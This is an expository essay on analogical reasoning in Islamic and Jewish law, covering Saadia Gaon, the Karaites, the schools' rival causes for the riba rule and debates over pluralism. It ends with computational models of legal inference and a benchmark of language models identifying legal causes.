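Douglas Walton, a specialist in informal logic, treats the conclusion of an analogy as provisional. We may conclude that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird, but we withdraw the conclusion if we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Walton lists four questions for testing a legal analogy:

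1. Is the claim true of the first case?
2. Are the two cases similar in the respect cited?
3. Do they differ in some important way?
4. Is there a third case that is also similar but has the opposite result?

These resemble several of the objections in al-Ghazali's manual of disputation. Komath argues that al-Ghazali explained both how to construct an analogy, as Brewer does, and how to challenge one, as Walton does, and that he added model answers to the challenges. Al-Ghazali also had a test for which similarities matter, which Walton and his colleagues later acknowledged their questions don't provide. But his test of suitability relies on five interests that he found in revelation, so a secular court borrowing his method would have to say which interests its own law protects.

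### Saadia Gaon and the Karaites

Jewish scholars in the Islamic world joined this debate in Arabic. Saadia Gaon (882–942), head of the Babylonian academy of Sura, wrote *Kitab Tahsil al-Shara'i' al-Sam'iyya*, a treatise against using qiyas in revealed law. His main opponents were the Karaites, Jews who accepted the Hebrew Bible but rejected the rabbis' oral law.

Saadia distinguished rational laws, such as the ban on murder, from laws known only through revelation. He allowed qiyas only for rational laws. In *Legal Comparability and Cultural Identity*, Joseph David connects this limit with Saadia's theory of knowledge. Saadia thought that just as we perceive every sound by hearing and every color by sight, we must learn the details of a law from the same source as the law itself. In his view, reason therefore can't supply the details of a law we know only from revelation. But the comparison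 with the senses is weak, because we can infer a sound we did not hear, for example by watching a distant hammer strike a nail.

Saadia's better argument was that revealed law seems arbitrary, and jurists can't safely use reason to add to laws whose details they can't explain by reason. He asked what reason could explain the law's distinctions between men and women, or the ritual of the red heifer, whose ashes purify people who have touched a corpse. *Systematizing God's Law* (Herman, 2016) compares this argument to al-Nazzam's.

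The treatise originally contained ten arguments against qiyas, of which David finds three in the surviving manuscript:

- **Punishment.** If an inferred law is only probable, a court should not punish someone for breaking it as severely as for breaking an explicit one, and certainly not with death.
- **Disagreement.** If jurists are searching for a single right answer, they may have to tolerate disagreement, but they shouldn't approve of it in advance.
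- **Teachers and students.** If every scholar may reason for himself, students no longer have to defer to their teachers.

The argument about punishment is the strongest, because a mistake can kill someone. The Hanafis seem to have had a similar worry, since they refused to use qiyas even for expiations. The argument about teachers will persuade only those who already think students should defer to their teachers.

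Ya'qub al-Qirqisani, a Karaite contemporary of Saadia, quoted and answered him in a legal code, *Kitab al-Anwar*. In the passages David cites, Saadia says the Karaites adopted qiyas because they needed rules and quantities that the Torah does not give. Both sides agreed that God would not leave people without guidance. Saadia found that guidance in the Mishnah and the Talmud, while the Karaites found it in analogy, "the guide that God established" for matters not explicit in scripture.

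Al-Qirqisani also tried to put legal interpretation on a firm theoretical basis. Ravitsky's *Logic and Epistemology in the Karaite Legal Methodology of Yaʽqūb al-Qirqisānī* describes how he applied nine principles of logic and epistemology to the written law. In the online translation *Stage 3 · Yaʿqūb al-Qirqisānī (10th c.)*, al-Qirqisani says that people must accept any conclusion inquiry leads to, even a new one, as long as no objection defeats it. Other Karaites were more cautious. According to Herman, al-Qirqisani reported that Benjamin al-Nahawandi, an earlier authority, avoided qiyas where he could and used it only when he had two premises.

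### Why a rabbi would deny that the rabbis used analogy

Saadia's position is surprising because the Talmud is full of inferences from one case to another. He argued that the rabbis already had the laws by tradition from Moses and had not used their thirteen rules to discover them. In his view, they listed the rules because the laws fell into thirteen types. He compared the rabbis to the Masoretes, the scholars who preserved the received text of the Hebrew Bible and drew their conclusions by studying it.

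Saadia supported this by arguing that since God described the Tabernacle, the portable sanctuary in the desert, in great detail, he would not have left any commandment unexplained. Saadia concluded that any explanation missing from scripture must be in the oral tradition, so there is nothing for qiyas to add.

This gave Saadia a strong answer to the Karaites. If the rabbis had worked out the law by their own reasoning, the Karaites could do the same and reach different conclusions. But if the rabbis had received it from Moses, anyone who rejected their tradition had lost part of the law. David nevertheless thinks Saadia's objection to qiyas came from his rationalist theology rather than this dispute, partly because the treatise relies on general philosophical arguments that a Muslim could also have used. Herman reads the rejection of qiyas as part of a coherent case against the Karaites.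 Both could be true, since Saadia may have sincerely believed a theory that also helped him in debate.

Later heads of the Babylonian academies took similar views. Hayya Gaon, for example, said that one of the Talmud's derivations was not a real proof and that the law was a received tradition. Such claims are sometimes historically accurate. Herman notes that recent scholars think the early rabbis derived some laws from verses and found verses for others they already had. The laws about the waste water and the falling wall existed before the rabbis found verses for them.

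But Saadia's theory does not explain why the rabbis argued so hard about whether their inferences were valid. Rabbi Tarfon and the Sages disagreed about how much the owner of a goring ox must pay, and both sides argued from the kal va-chomer. If Moses had handed down the answer, at least one side had lost it and was trying to recover it by reasoning. Maimonides's later position fits the Talmud better. He accepted that the rabbis had derived laws by inference, but held that only authorized institutions could do so, which still excluded the Karaites.

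## What happens when jurists find different features in the same case?

In the dispute over the goring ox, the halakha could follow only one side. Muslim jurists had many disputes that nobody ever settled for the whole community. In the best-known example, the schools of law drew different causes from a single report about six goods, so they still apply different rules.

### Six goods and three causes

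In this report, the Prophet says that anyone who exchanges gold for gold, silver for silver, wheat for wheat, barley for barley, dates for dates or salt for salt must exchange equal amounts on the spot. Any excess is riba, a term for unlawful gain that also covers interest on loans. If the goods are of different kinds, the amounts may differ, but neither side may delay. El-Gamal (2001), in *An Economic Explication of the Prohibition of Ribā in Classical Islamic Jurisprudence*, translates a second report, in which a Companion named Bilal had traded two measures of poor dates for one of good dates. The Prophet told him that this was riba and he should sell the poor dates and buy the good ones with the money.

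The report on the six goods gives no reason for the rule, so jurists had to extract one:

- The Hanafis hold that the cause is that people sell these goods by volume or weight.
- The Shafi'is divide the goods into two groups. Gold and silver fall under the rule because they serve as money, and the other four because they are food.
- The Malikis divide them in the same way, but limit the second group to food that people can store.
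- The Zahiris, the literalist school to which Ibn Hazm belonged, reject analogy and apply the rule only to the six goods in the report.

The table shows whether someone may exchange unequal amounts of the same thing on the spot.

| Goods | Hanafi | Shafi'i | Maliki | Zahiri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | no | no | no | yes |
| Apples | only if people sell them by number | no | yes | yes |
| Iron | no | yes | yes | yes |

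Three schools agree about rice, but one relies on its being a food, another on its storing well, and the third on its being sold by volume or weight. Their agreement therefore doesn't support any one of these causes over the others. The causes lead to different rulings on apples and iron, but no text that all the schools accept contains a ruling on either. The Malikis and Zahiris both exempt apples, the Malikis because apples are perishable and the Zahiris because they exempt everything not listed in the report.

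The Maliki rulings on food come from *Chapter 34* of the *Risala*, a manual of Maliki law, and from its commentary. The chapter extends the rule to millet and beans. It also extends it to condiments such as honey and vinegar, presumably because salt is on the Prophet's list. It still forbids delay in exchanging any food for another, even melons.

A questioner on IslamQA asks whether the Maliki storage condition still makes sense now that freezers can store every kind of food. The commentary on the *Risala* suggests an answer by exempting apples even where people manage to store them, because apples are not a major source of nourishment. This preserves the ruling on apples but changes the cause from "people can store it" to something closer to "people store it and live on it", which fits honey and vinegar badly.

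Jurists who agreed on the cause could still reach different rulings, because they also disagreed about when two goods are of the same kind. The *Risala* treats wheat and barley as one kind, although the Prophet's report lists them separately. It also treats the meat of sheep, cattle and gazelles as one kind. Among Malik's followers, Ibn al-Qasim held that there were several kinds of beans, and Ibn Wahb held that there was only one.

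### Arguing about the cause

Each school used the objections from the manuals of disputation against the others. Wahb (2024), in *From Gold to Paper*, reports a Shafi'i counterexample to the Hanafi cause, "sold by weight". A buyer may pay gold now for iron to be delivered later, though both are sold by weight. If weight were the cause, the delay would be unlawful. The Hanafis can answer that people weigh gold and iron in different ways, so the two don't share the feature. This answer saves their cause but makes it narrower than "sold by weight".

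Nomani reports in *The Interpretative Debate of the Classical Islamic Jurists on Riba (Usury)* that the Hanafis objected in turn that "food" is too general to be a useful cause. One version of the Hanbali position combines the two causes, so that the rule covers food only if people sell it by volume or weight. The Shafi'is once held a similar view but abandoned it. The combination survives more counterexamples than either cause alone, but its supporters must show that both parts matter.

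The philosopher Averroes, a Maliki jurist, sided with the Hanafis. He thought the rule was meant to prevent gross unfairness, and that a fair exchange is one of equal value. People can use prices to work out equal value for unlike things, so a horse worth fifty should fetch ten garments worth five each. Goods that people weigh or measure are much alike within each kind, so equal quantities have roughly equal value. Nobody needs to exchange wheat for wheat, and anyone who does so should give and receive the same amount.

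This argument does not easily explain the case of Bilal's dates, which were clearly not alike, since he gave two measures for one. El-Gamal answers that the Prophet made Bilal discover what each kind was worth by sending him to the market. This purpose is sensible, but it would apply equally to apples sold by number, which the Hanafis exempt. Two early authorities went further and proposed unequal value or unequal benefit as the cause itself. Other jurists rejected both proposals because the Prophet allowed people to exchange different kinds of goods in unequal amounts.

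### Is every qualified jurist correct?

If God attached the rule to one feature, at least two of the three schools are wrong. Legal theorists asked whether this was the right way to think about such disputes.

One group, which included al-Ghazali, held that every qualified jurist is correct on questions that no conclusive text settles, because God has not fixed an answer to them. In their view, a jurist who has searched properly and follows his own conclusion has found the law that applies to him. By this reasoning, a traveler who can't see Mecca has a duty to face where the signs point, and he fulfills it even if Mecca is in another direction.

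The other group held that one answer is correct and that jurists who miss it are mistaken but excused. They cited a saying of the Prophet that a judge who strives and is right earns two rewards, while one who strives and is wrong earns one. The saying favors this view, since it describes one of the judges as wrong. The first group can answer that a judge may be wrong about the facts, such as who owns a piece of property, without being wrong about the law, but nothing in the saying limits it to facts.

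Under both theories, a jurist should follow his own conclusion, so the choice between them matters more to a layperson, who has to decide which jurist to follow. If every jurist is correct, no qualified opinion is more likely to be true than another, and a layperson may reasonably follow whichever school is nearest. If only one is correct, he should look for the more learned and honest jurist, as a patient would when doctors disagree. IslamOnline's *jurisprudential disagreement among scholars* states that anyone who adopts an opinion from a reasonable dispute among jurists is blameless. This is compatible with both theories, because a person can be blameless for following a mistaken opinion.

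A layperson who chooses a school anew for each question can avoid most restrictions. Suppose a merchant follows the Hanafis on apples, which he sells by number, and the Shafi'is on iron. He may then trade apples for apples and iron for iron in unequal amounts, although neither school allows both trades. The Malikis allow both. Many jurists forbade people to collect the easiest rulings. The ban is easier to justify if only one jurist is correct, because the merchant is then ignoring who is right.

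The theory that every jurist is correct also has difficulty with exchanges between people who follow different schools. If a Shafi'i gives a Maliki two baskets of apples for one, the exchange is unlawful for the Shafi'i and lawful for the Maliki. If they quarrel over it, a judge has to decide whether the exchange was valid, and he can't do that by saying both schools are correct.

### How a school settles on one opinion

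Most people never had to choose among all the opinions jurists had held, because each school (madhhab) narrowed the range of its own opinions. On this process, Komath cites Talal al-Azem's *Rule-Formulation and Binding Precedent in the Madhhab-Law Tradition* (2017), a study of a commentary by the fifteenth-century Hanafi Ibn Qutlubugha. "Binding precedent" in the title means a rule that a school's jurists have settled on over time, not a court's judgment.

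Wahb shows how the Shafi'is settled the cause for gold and silver. Early specialists examined al-Shafi'i's statements, weighed the different positions within the school and applied them to new cases. They left several candidates:

- **No cause.** The rule applies to gold and silver simply because they are gold and silver. Al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century authority, called this view "weak and uncommon".
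- **The value of things.** Al-Shirazi, the debater from Baghdad, thought that the cause was that people value other things in gold and silver. His contemporary Abu al-Tayyib al-Tabari considered this wrong. Critics pointed out that the rule also covers gold dust and gold vessels, which people don't use to measure value.
- **The kind of thing that serves as money.** This became the school's authorized opinion.

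Al-Subki, the historian who preserved the Nishapur debates, observed that gold jewelry falls under the rule although people don't normally pay with it. The authorized opinion therefore has to define the cause as belonging to a kind of thing that people mostly use as money, rather than as the particular object's use as money. When a later Shafi'i manual again described the cause as the value of things, a nineteenth-century commentator interpreted the phrase to agree with the authorized opinion. The school thus narrowed its range of opinions by reinterpreting some of them as well as refuting others.

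A student who knows only the basic manual may therefore get the law wrong. The *Risala* forbids the unequal exchange of dried fruits, and its commentary applies this rule to walnuts and almonds. But the commentary then calls this position weak and says the "well-known" Maliki view allows such exchanges.

Jurists can disagree about how a settled opinion applies to a new case. The Shafi'is traditionally exempted copper coins from the rule on gold and silver. Some modern writers argue that paper money resembles copper coins, which would make certain transactions with interest lawful. Wahb replies that the Shafi'is disregarded copper coins because gold and silver still dominated trade and copper's value was unstable. On this reading, the exemption depended on economic conditions that have since changed, and the school's own cause for the rule can extend it to modern currencies.

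### Why the Mishnah records losing opinions

The rabbis narrowed their range of opinions by majority vote but also recorded the minority opinions. Tractate Eduyot of the Mishnah gives two opposite reasons for keeping this record. According to Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Eduyot.1.5*, the first is that a later court may prefer the minority's opinion and rely on it. The passage adds that a court can overturn another court's decision only if it is greater in both wisdom and number. It isn't clear whether a recorded minority opinion exempts the later court from this condition or only gives a court that meets it something to rely on.

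According to Rabbi Judah in Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Eduyot.1.6*, recording a rejected opinion helps keep it out of use. If someone claims to have received a ruling by tradition, others can tell him that he heard the opinion of the sage who was overruled. Islamic manuals that label an opinion "weak" can both warn students against it and preserve it for a jurist who might want to argue for it again.

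Posen Library's *Mishnah Eduyyot* gives a third reason for recording the rejected opinions of Hillel and his rival Shammai, which is to teach later generations not to insist on their own opinions, since even these two "fathers of the world" did not.

The Talmud (Eruvin 13b) reports that the followers of Hillel and Shammai, known as the House of Hillel and the House of Shammai, argued for three years over whose view was the halakha (Jewish law). A heavenly voice then declared that both views were "the words of the living God", but that the halakha followed the House of Hillel. The Talmud explains that this was because the House of Hillel were kind and modest, and taught their opponents' rulings as well as their own, even putting their opponents' first.

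The voice separates the worth of an opinion from its use in practice. Jews still study the House of Shammai's views as part of the Torah but do not act on them. Both theories of the Muslim jurists, by contrast, let people act on a losing opinion as long as a qualified jurist holds it. The Talmud explains the preference for the House of Hillel by its conduct rather than the quality of its arguments, although scholars who study their opponents' reasons are probably more likely to be right.

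### Counting votes and counting reasons

Majority rule does not always give a clear result. Jewish Virtual Library's *Majority Rule* describes a dispute among authorities over whether scholars who reach the same conclusion for different reasons form a binding majority.

Rice shows how much can depend on this. Imagine a court with one Hanafi, one Shafi'i and one Maliki, who must decide whether people may exchange unequal amounts of rice. If they vote on the ruling, all three forbid it. If they vote on each proposed cause, all three causes fail:

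| Proposed cause | Hanafi | Shafi'i | Maliki | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People sell it by volume or weight. | yes | no | no | rejected 2–1 |
| It is food. | no | yes | no | rejected 2–1 |
| It is food that people can store. | no | no | yes | rejected 2–1 |

The court would then have no accepted reason to forbid an exchange that every judge thinks is unlawful. Counting rulings seems better when the court only has to decide about rice. But if later judges want to extend the decision to apples, they need to know the cause, which they can't learn from the unanimous vote.

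Authorities also disagreed about whether a majority should outweigh a wiser minority. Some medieval scholars preferred the minority. The question first arose in a responsum of Hayya Gaon about a court's decision in an actual case, so it is unclear whether he would have applied his answer to halakha in general.

Akavia ben Mehalalel, an early sage, held four opinions against the majority and refused to give them up. In *Mishnayos Eduyos Perek 5 Mishnah 7*, Akavia is on his deathbed and tells his son to retract them. When the son asks why he never retracted them himself, Akavia replies that he and his opponents had each heard their traditions from many people. His son has heard one tradition from a single person and the other from many, so he should follow the many. Akavia thinks he and his son should reach different conclusions because they have different evidence, and he doesn't say that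 he was wrong.

### Does disputation support pluralism?

Komath argues that the structured debates of Muslim jurists gave legal pluralism a logical basis. He says jurists debate to show that rival positions can be equally valid, not to find a single truth or resolve a conflict. Since probable arguments on both sides can survive objections, people may legitimately practice both positions. He connects this with the way the four Sunni schools recognize one another.

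Disputation forces a jurist to state his opponent's reasons and to admit that his own conclusion is only probable. After centuries of argument about the six goods, the Hanafis and Shafi'is can each explain why the other's cause is reasonable. *Scholarly Differences in Islamic Jurisprudence* says that Muslims have long accommodated the four schools' differences over detailed rulings. Laabdi writes in *ᶜIlm al-ikhtilāf in Modern Western and Muslim Studies of Juristic Disagreement* that disagreement also became its own field of study.

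But Komath's account of the debaters' aims is hard to reconcile with the debates. Al-Juwayni conceded to al-Shirazi, which would make little sense if the aim was to show that both were right. Another opinion about gold and silver prevailed over al-Shirazi's within his own school. Nomani finds that the schools' rulings on riba converged as jurists responded to one another's arguments. His evidence is slight, mainly a concession by al-Ghazali and the combined Hanbali cause, but it suggests that debate can reduce disagreement as well as justify it.

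Surviving an objection is also a weak form of validity, because two arguments may both survive when nobody has yet found the flaw in one of them. To conclude that people may act on either, a jurist must also assume either that every qualified jurist is correct or that mistaken ones are excused. Al-Ghazali held the first view, so his pluralism did not have to come from his theory of debate.

Training in disputation did not always make jurists generous to rival schools. ISB, a British Muslim organization, quotes a maxim of al-Karkhi, the Hanafi who allowed causes to have exceptions. Al-Karkhi held that if a verse of the Qur'an disagrees with the Hanafi school, either another verse has abrogated it or people have misunderstood it. One could read this charitably as a presumption that the school's founders knew the verse and had an answer, but it still leaves little room for a rival school to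 have read the verse correctly.

The rabbis of the Talmud argued at least as intensely as Muslim jurists and recorded both sides, yet they usually looked for one ruling to follow. Traditions that value debate can therefore differ greatly in their attitudes to practice. Debate alone may also be unable to produce a single answer. Washofsky, in *Beyond the letter of the law*, criticizes the view that a neutral legal method can separate right halakhic answers from wrong ones, which he thinks mistakes law for a set of rules that one can apply mechanically. If he is right, a community that wants one ruling has to get it from something other than argument, such as a vote or a recognized authority. Muslim jurists had no such procedure for the whole community, and this probably did more than their theory of debate to preserve several schools.

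### Who may disagree

Both systems allow disagreement only among people who have the right training and accept the same sources. This limit helps jurists argue by counterexample, because a counterexample works only if both sides accept the ruling in the third case, as the Hanafis accept that a buyer may pay gold in advance for iron. Someone who rejects the source of that ruling can deny it.

The limit also excludes people who know the sources well. Al-Juwayni and others held that the Zahiris' dissent did not prevent a consensus, because the Zahiris rejected qiyas. The rabbis likewise treated the Karaites as outsiders, although both groups read the same Torah. Disagreement about belief was more dangerous than disagreement about points of law, and *Scholarly Differences* notes that disputes over doctrine can approach the limits of orthodoxy. *‘Is Every Mujtahid Correct?’ and the Implications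 of Holding Incorrect Theological Beliefs* (Anchassi and Gleave, 2024) presents a discussion by the nineteenth-century Shi'i jurist Mirza al-Qummi, who considers whether every jurist is correct together with the fate of people who hold false beliefs about God.

Qualified scholars could also be punished for some kinds of dissent, even though the Talmud calls two opposing views the words of the living God. When the Sanhedrin, the supreme court, existed, a scholar who told people to act against its ruling became a "rebellious scholar" and faced the death penalty, though he could still teach his opinion as theory. In a famous story (Bava Metzia 59b), Rabbi Eliezer rejects the majority's ruling on an oven, and a heavenly voice supports him. Rabbi Joshua answers that the Torah "is not in heaven", and the majority puts Rabbi Eliezer under a ban for holding to his view.

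The people a ruling affected had even less say. Al-Juwayni and al-Shirazi debated whether an adult virgin must consent to her marriage, but no such woman took part. Jurists might ask a merchant whether people sell apples by weight or by number, but not whether the method of sale should decide the case.

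## Can a machine find the operative feature?

Muslim jurists drew three causes from one report about six goods, and centuries of argument did not settle which was right. A mechanical procedure would at least give everyone the same answer from the same cases. Researchers have written such procedures for both traditions. Others have tested language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which answer legal questions without following a set procedure.

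### A table with one blank

Michael Abraham built a model of the Talmudic inferences with two computer scientists. In *The Logical Hermeneutic Principles as the Cornerstones of Non-Deductive Inferences* (Abraham, Gabbay and Schild, 2009), known cases and laws form a table with one blank cell. The researchers try each possible answer in the blank and work out the simplest hidden structure that would explain the completed table. They keep the answer that needs the simpler structure.

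Their main example (Kiddushin 5a–b) is about marriage, which has two stages in Jewish law. After the first, betrothal, the woman needs a divorce before she can marry anyone else. The second completes the marriage. The rabbis knew that a man can betroth a woman with money, with a document or by intercourse, and that either the bridal canopy or intercourse completes the marriage. Rav Huna, a Babylonian sage, held that the canopy can bring about betrothal too.

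| Act | Completes marriage | Effects betrothal |
|---|---|---|
| Money | no | yes |
| Canopy | yes | ? |

Rav Huna argued by kal va-chomer. Money cannot complete a marriage, yet it creates a betrothal, so the canopy, which can complete a marriage, should certainly create a betrothal.

The model explains the table by hidden properties that acts have and legal results require. Suppose Rav Huna is right. One property is then enough. Money has it at strength 1 and the canopy at strength 2, while betrothal requires strength 1 and marriage requires strength 2. (Strengths of 0 and 1 would not work, because betrothal would then require nothing and any act at all would effect it.)

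If Rav Huna is wrong, money effects betrothal but not marriage, and the canopy effects marriage but not betrothal. A single scale of strength can't produce this pattern, because each act would have to be stronger than the other. Explaining the table would then take two separate properties, so the model favors his answer.

### What a refutation does to the table

The Talmud objects that money, unlike a bridal canopy, can redeem the second tithe, the share of their produce that farmers in ancient Israel set aside to eat in Jerusalem.

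| Act | Completes marriage | Effects betrothal | Redeems second tithe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | no | yes | yes |
| Canopy | yes | ? | no |

The canopy is now the stronger act in one column and money in another, so even Rav Huna's answer takes two properties. Calling them A and B, one can explain the table under each answer as follows:

| | If the canopy effects betrothal | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
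| Money has | A at strength 1, and B | B |
| The canopy has | A at strength 2 | A |
| Betrothal requires | A at strength 1 | B |
| Marriage requires | A at strength 2 | A |
| Redemption requires | A at strength 1, and B | B |

Since the number of properties no longer separates the answers, the researchers compare them by drawing a diagram for each. Every legal result is a point, and arrows run from harder-to-achieve results to easier ones. The diagram for Rav Huna's answer is connected, while the one for the opposite answer is in two separate pieces, which they count as less simple. But the opposite answer has only two points, because betrothal and redemption have identical columns, while Rav Huna's has three. When each answer is simpler in some respect, the model does not rank one above the other. This matches the Talmud, where a refutation reopens the question without proving the opposite.

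The researchers partly designed the model to get this result. At first they compared only the number of properties and the number of strengths each property could take. By that standard the opposite answer was simpler, since neither of its properties needed two strengths. The tithe would then have proved that the canopy does not effect betrothal. They added the comparison of diagrams because the Talmud does not draw that conclusion. They report that the finished model also fits other Talmudic discussions, which is better evidence if they did not adjust the rules again to fit those.

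The model does explain why the Talmud usually treats one refutation of a kal va-chomer as enough, even when the argument has a second form that the refutation seems to miss. In Rav Huna's argument, one can infer from the marriage column that the canopy is stronger than money, or from the money row that betrothal is easier to effect than marriage. The tithe seems to count only against the first form, because it has no bearing on which stage of marriage is easier. Someone could therefore switch to the second form, much as Rabbi Tarfon rearranged his argument about the ox, but the Talmud very rarely does this. The model has only one argument, because an explanation must cover the whole table. Once both answers need two properties, neither form gives a reason to prefer Rav Huna's answer.

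### The rest of the canopy discussion

The Talmud next compares the canopy with intercourse, which effects both betrothal and marriage. This is a binyan av, since nothing indicates that either act is stronger. Rav Huna's answer, that the canopy effects betrothal, explains everything with one property at a single strength, while the rival answer needs the same property at two strengths. His answer is again simpler, but only slightly, whereas in the kal va-chomer the rival answer needed an extra property. This fits the traditional view that a binyan av is the weaker argument and easier to refute.

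The rabbis refute it by pointing out that intercourse also acquires a levirate widow (a childless widow whom her late husband's brother marries), while the canopy does not. They then combine money and intercourse through their common denominator. Under the model's rules, each answer now requires two properties and produces a connected diagram with four points. But the arrows reverse direction twice in the diagram for the opposite answer and only once in Rav Huna's, so his answer ranks higher.

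The next objection is that money and intercourse both bring a benefit, and the canopy does not. Benefit is a possible hidden property rather than another legal result that an act can produce, so the researchers have to add it by hand as a restriction on the properties the model may use.

Rav Huna's side turns to a third source case, the document. The Talmud objects that a document can also end a marriage, since a husband divorces his wife with one, so the rabbis combine all three cases. The last objection is that money, intercourse and a document can each take effect against a woman's will, which the canopy never does. Rav Huna replies that money can do so with a maidservant but not in marriage, so the three cases do not share the feature.

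### Counting properties without naming them

The model counts hidden properties and compares their strengths but does not identify them. If nobody had mentioned benefit, we would know property A only by its letter. Abraham, Gabbay and Schild accept this and leave it to specialists in the law to identify the properties. This is a serious gap for a jurist, who has to know what the operative feature is before he can look for it in a case outside the table.

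The model also assumes that the laws in a table belong together. The researchers illustrate the problem with Ruthie, who likes jazz but hates reading fiction. By the logic of kal va-chomer, Esther, who hates even jazz, must hate fiction too. In a traditional example, a four-cornered garment must have fringes but does not need a mezuzah, the parchment that Jews fix to a doorpost. A doorpost does need a mezuzah, so by the same logic it should certainly have fringes.

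This table is the same as Rav Huna's, with the garment in place of money and the doorpost in place of the canopy, so the model would favor requiring fringes on doorposts. The usual reply is that the law of the mezuzah has nothing to do with garments, so a garment isn't really exempt from it and the cell should be empty. That is surely right, but it means people must decide which laws bear on one another before the procedure starts, and that decision is a large part of finding an operative feature.

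### An algorithm for elimination

In July 2026 a computer scientist published a procedure for elimination, the Islamic method of listing candidate causes and striking out all but one. Abdelwahab (2026), in *Computational Extraction of Legal Causes via al-Şabr wa al-Taqsim*, uses an example from the Shafi'i law of purification. A person who is ritually impure must normally wash with water before praying, but may sometimes use clean dust. The ruling depends on five facts, each of which is either true or false:

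- The person has a minor impurity.
- Water is available.
- The person has a valid excuse for using dust.
- The time for the prayer has come.
- Suitable dust is available.

Five such facts give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations, and jurists supply a ruling for each. Dust is permissible in only three of them. In all three, the person is impure, the time has come and there is suitable dust. The four rows that meet these requirements are:

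| Water available | Valid excuse | May the person use dust? |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no |

The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It lists every partial description of a case. A description can require each fact to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 descriptions.
2. It finds the rows that fit each description and keeps the description as a rule if all those rows have the same ruling. "There is no suitable dust" fits 16 rows, all of which forbid using dust, so it is a rule. "The person is impure and has no water" fits eight rows, of which two permit it and six forbid it, so it is not.
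3. It deletes any rule that contains a shorter rule with the same ruling.
4. It sorts the facts in the rules that permit dust. A fact that appears in all of them is a condition, and whatever else a rule contains is a candidate cause.

Of the 243 descriptions, 59 fit both rows that permit dust and rows that forbid it. The other 184 are rules, and deleting those that only add details to a shorter rule leaves six. Two of these permit dust and four forbid it. Together, the six mean that a person may use dust if he is impure, the time for prayer has come, there is suitable dust, and either he has no water or he has an excuse. The algorithm classifies impurity, time and dust as conditions, and lack of water and an excuse as alternative candidate causes.

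It can also detect an obstacle of the kind that bars a murderer from inheriting. An obstacle would appear in a rule that forbids dust for a reason other than a missing condition or cause, but this example has no such rule.

### What the algorithm needs from jurists

The mathematics is sound. Abdelwahab notes that the shortened rules match those produced by a method that logicians and engineers developed in the 1950s to simplify logical formulas. The difficulties are in what jurists must provide before the algorithm can start.

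The algorithm requires a complete table. In the example, jurists have already ruled on every row, so the algorithm shortens a list of existing rulings rather than extending one to a new case. In the earlier wine example, the jurist had rulings on only three drinks. To run the algorithm on wine, someone would first have to decide whether an intoxicating drink without a pungent smell is lawful, a question the known cases left open.

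The vocabulary must also be fixed. Abdelwahab calls a chapter of law "closed" if its existing concepts can describe every future case. A new illness causes no problem if jurists can classify it as a valid excuse, but someone still has to decide whether it is one, a step jurists call verification. If a case needs a new concept, the chapter was not closed and jurists must rebuild the table.

The algorithm cannot determine suitability either. It finds the role of any feature in the table, relevant or not, but not whether the feature serves the purpose of the law. Abdelwahab leaves that assessment to jurists and describes the results only as candidates.

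The line between conditions and causes is partly arbitrary too. If only one rule leads to the ruling, every fact in that rule counts as a condition and none is left to be the cause. This happens with wine if intoxication alone makes a drink unlawful. The algorithm would label intoxication a condition, and a jurist would have to relabel it as the cause. Abdelwahab acknowledges that this relabeling does not follow from the table. Al-Ghazali had raised a similar objection to co-presence and co-absence.

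The method is more promising as a way to organize settled law. The number of descriptions grows quickly with the number of facts, from 243 for five facts to 59,049 for ten, but jurists can divide the work. A table for prayer can treat "the person is pure" as one fact, taken from the table for purification. With three other facts, the prayer table has 16 rows instead of the 256 in a combined table. Abdelwahab also suggests writing out the tables of different schools to see where they differ. For goods under the rule on riba, this could show which combinations of features the schools treat differently, though not which school had found the right cause.

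Rahman, Iqbal and Soufi, whose date-liquor example opened this account of qiyas, formalized a different part of the method. They treat qiyas as a game between a proponent and an opponent, based on al-Shirazi's theory of debate. Each player must give evidence for an assertion when the other asks, and the proponent succeeds if he can answer every permissible challenge. A computer could check that each move follows the rules, but the players would still have to supply the causes and the counterexamples.

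### Can language models identify a cause?

Language models need no table and have no fixed vocabulary, so they might be able to do what these procedures leave to people. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 718 questions from 38 legal texts. The texts span about 1,200 years and seven schools: the four surviving Sunni schools, the Zahiris, and the Twelver and Zaydi Shi'is. The questions cover 13 kinds of task, from naming a book's author to explaining the cause of a ruling.

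Two of the tasks are close to qiyas. In one, with 63 questions, the model must identify the cause of a ruling and explain the reasoning behind it. In the other, with only 12, it must apply a legal principle to new facts. The researchers ran each task twice, once with the question alone and once with a few sample questions and answers included. The table gives the results for six of the nine models.

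| Model | Cause, no samples | Cause, with samples | New facts, no samples | New facts, with samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 77.8% | 9 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 71.4% | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8% | 74.6% | 10 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Grok-4 | 77.8% | 74.6% | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 65.1% | 76.2% | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 34.9% | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

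OpenAI's GPT-5 did best at identifying causes, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on new facts. Claude's score on new facts fell from 83.3% to 58.3% when it was given samples, a difference of only three answers. Five other models improved by one or two answers. Across all nine models, correct answers went from 53 to 54 out of 108, so there is no sign that samples helped or hurt at this task.

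The questions are easier than they sound. In one sample question about causes, a sale of "one of two garments" is invalid if nobody says which garment, and the model must explain the cause and connect it with munaza'a, a dispute between the parties. The question therefore already contains the main part of the answer, the risk of a dispute. In a sample question about new facts, the model is given the principle that people may not sell what they don't own and must apply it to a car that the seller intends to buy next week. The model has to recognize that the seller does not own the car yet. Jurists call this verification, and it is the least disputed step. If the other questions are similar, these tasks mostly test whether a model can explain a known cause or apply a stated rule.

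### Right answers and the reasons for them

Another language model, OpenAI's o3, graded the answers against reference answers that a specialist in Islamic law had prepared from the texts. Two other specialists independently graded a sample of 140 answers. Their agreement was good, at about 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

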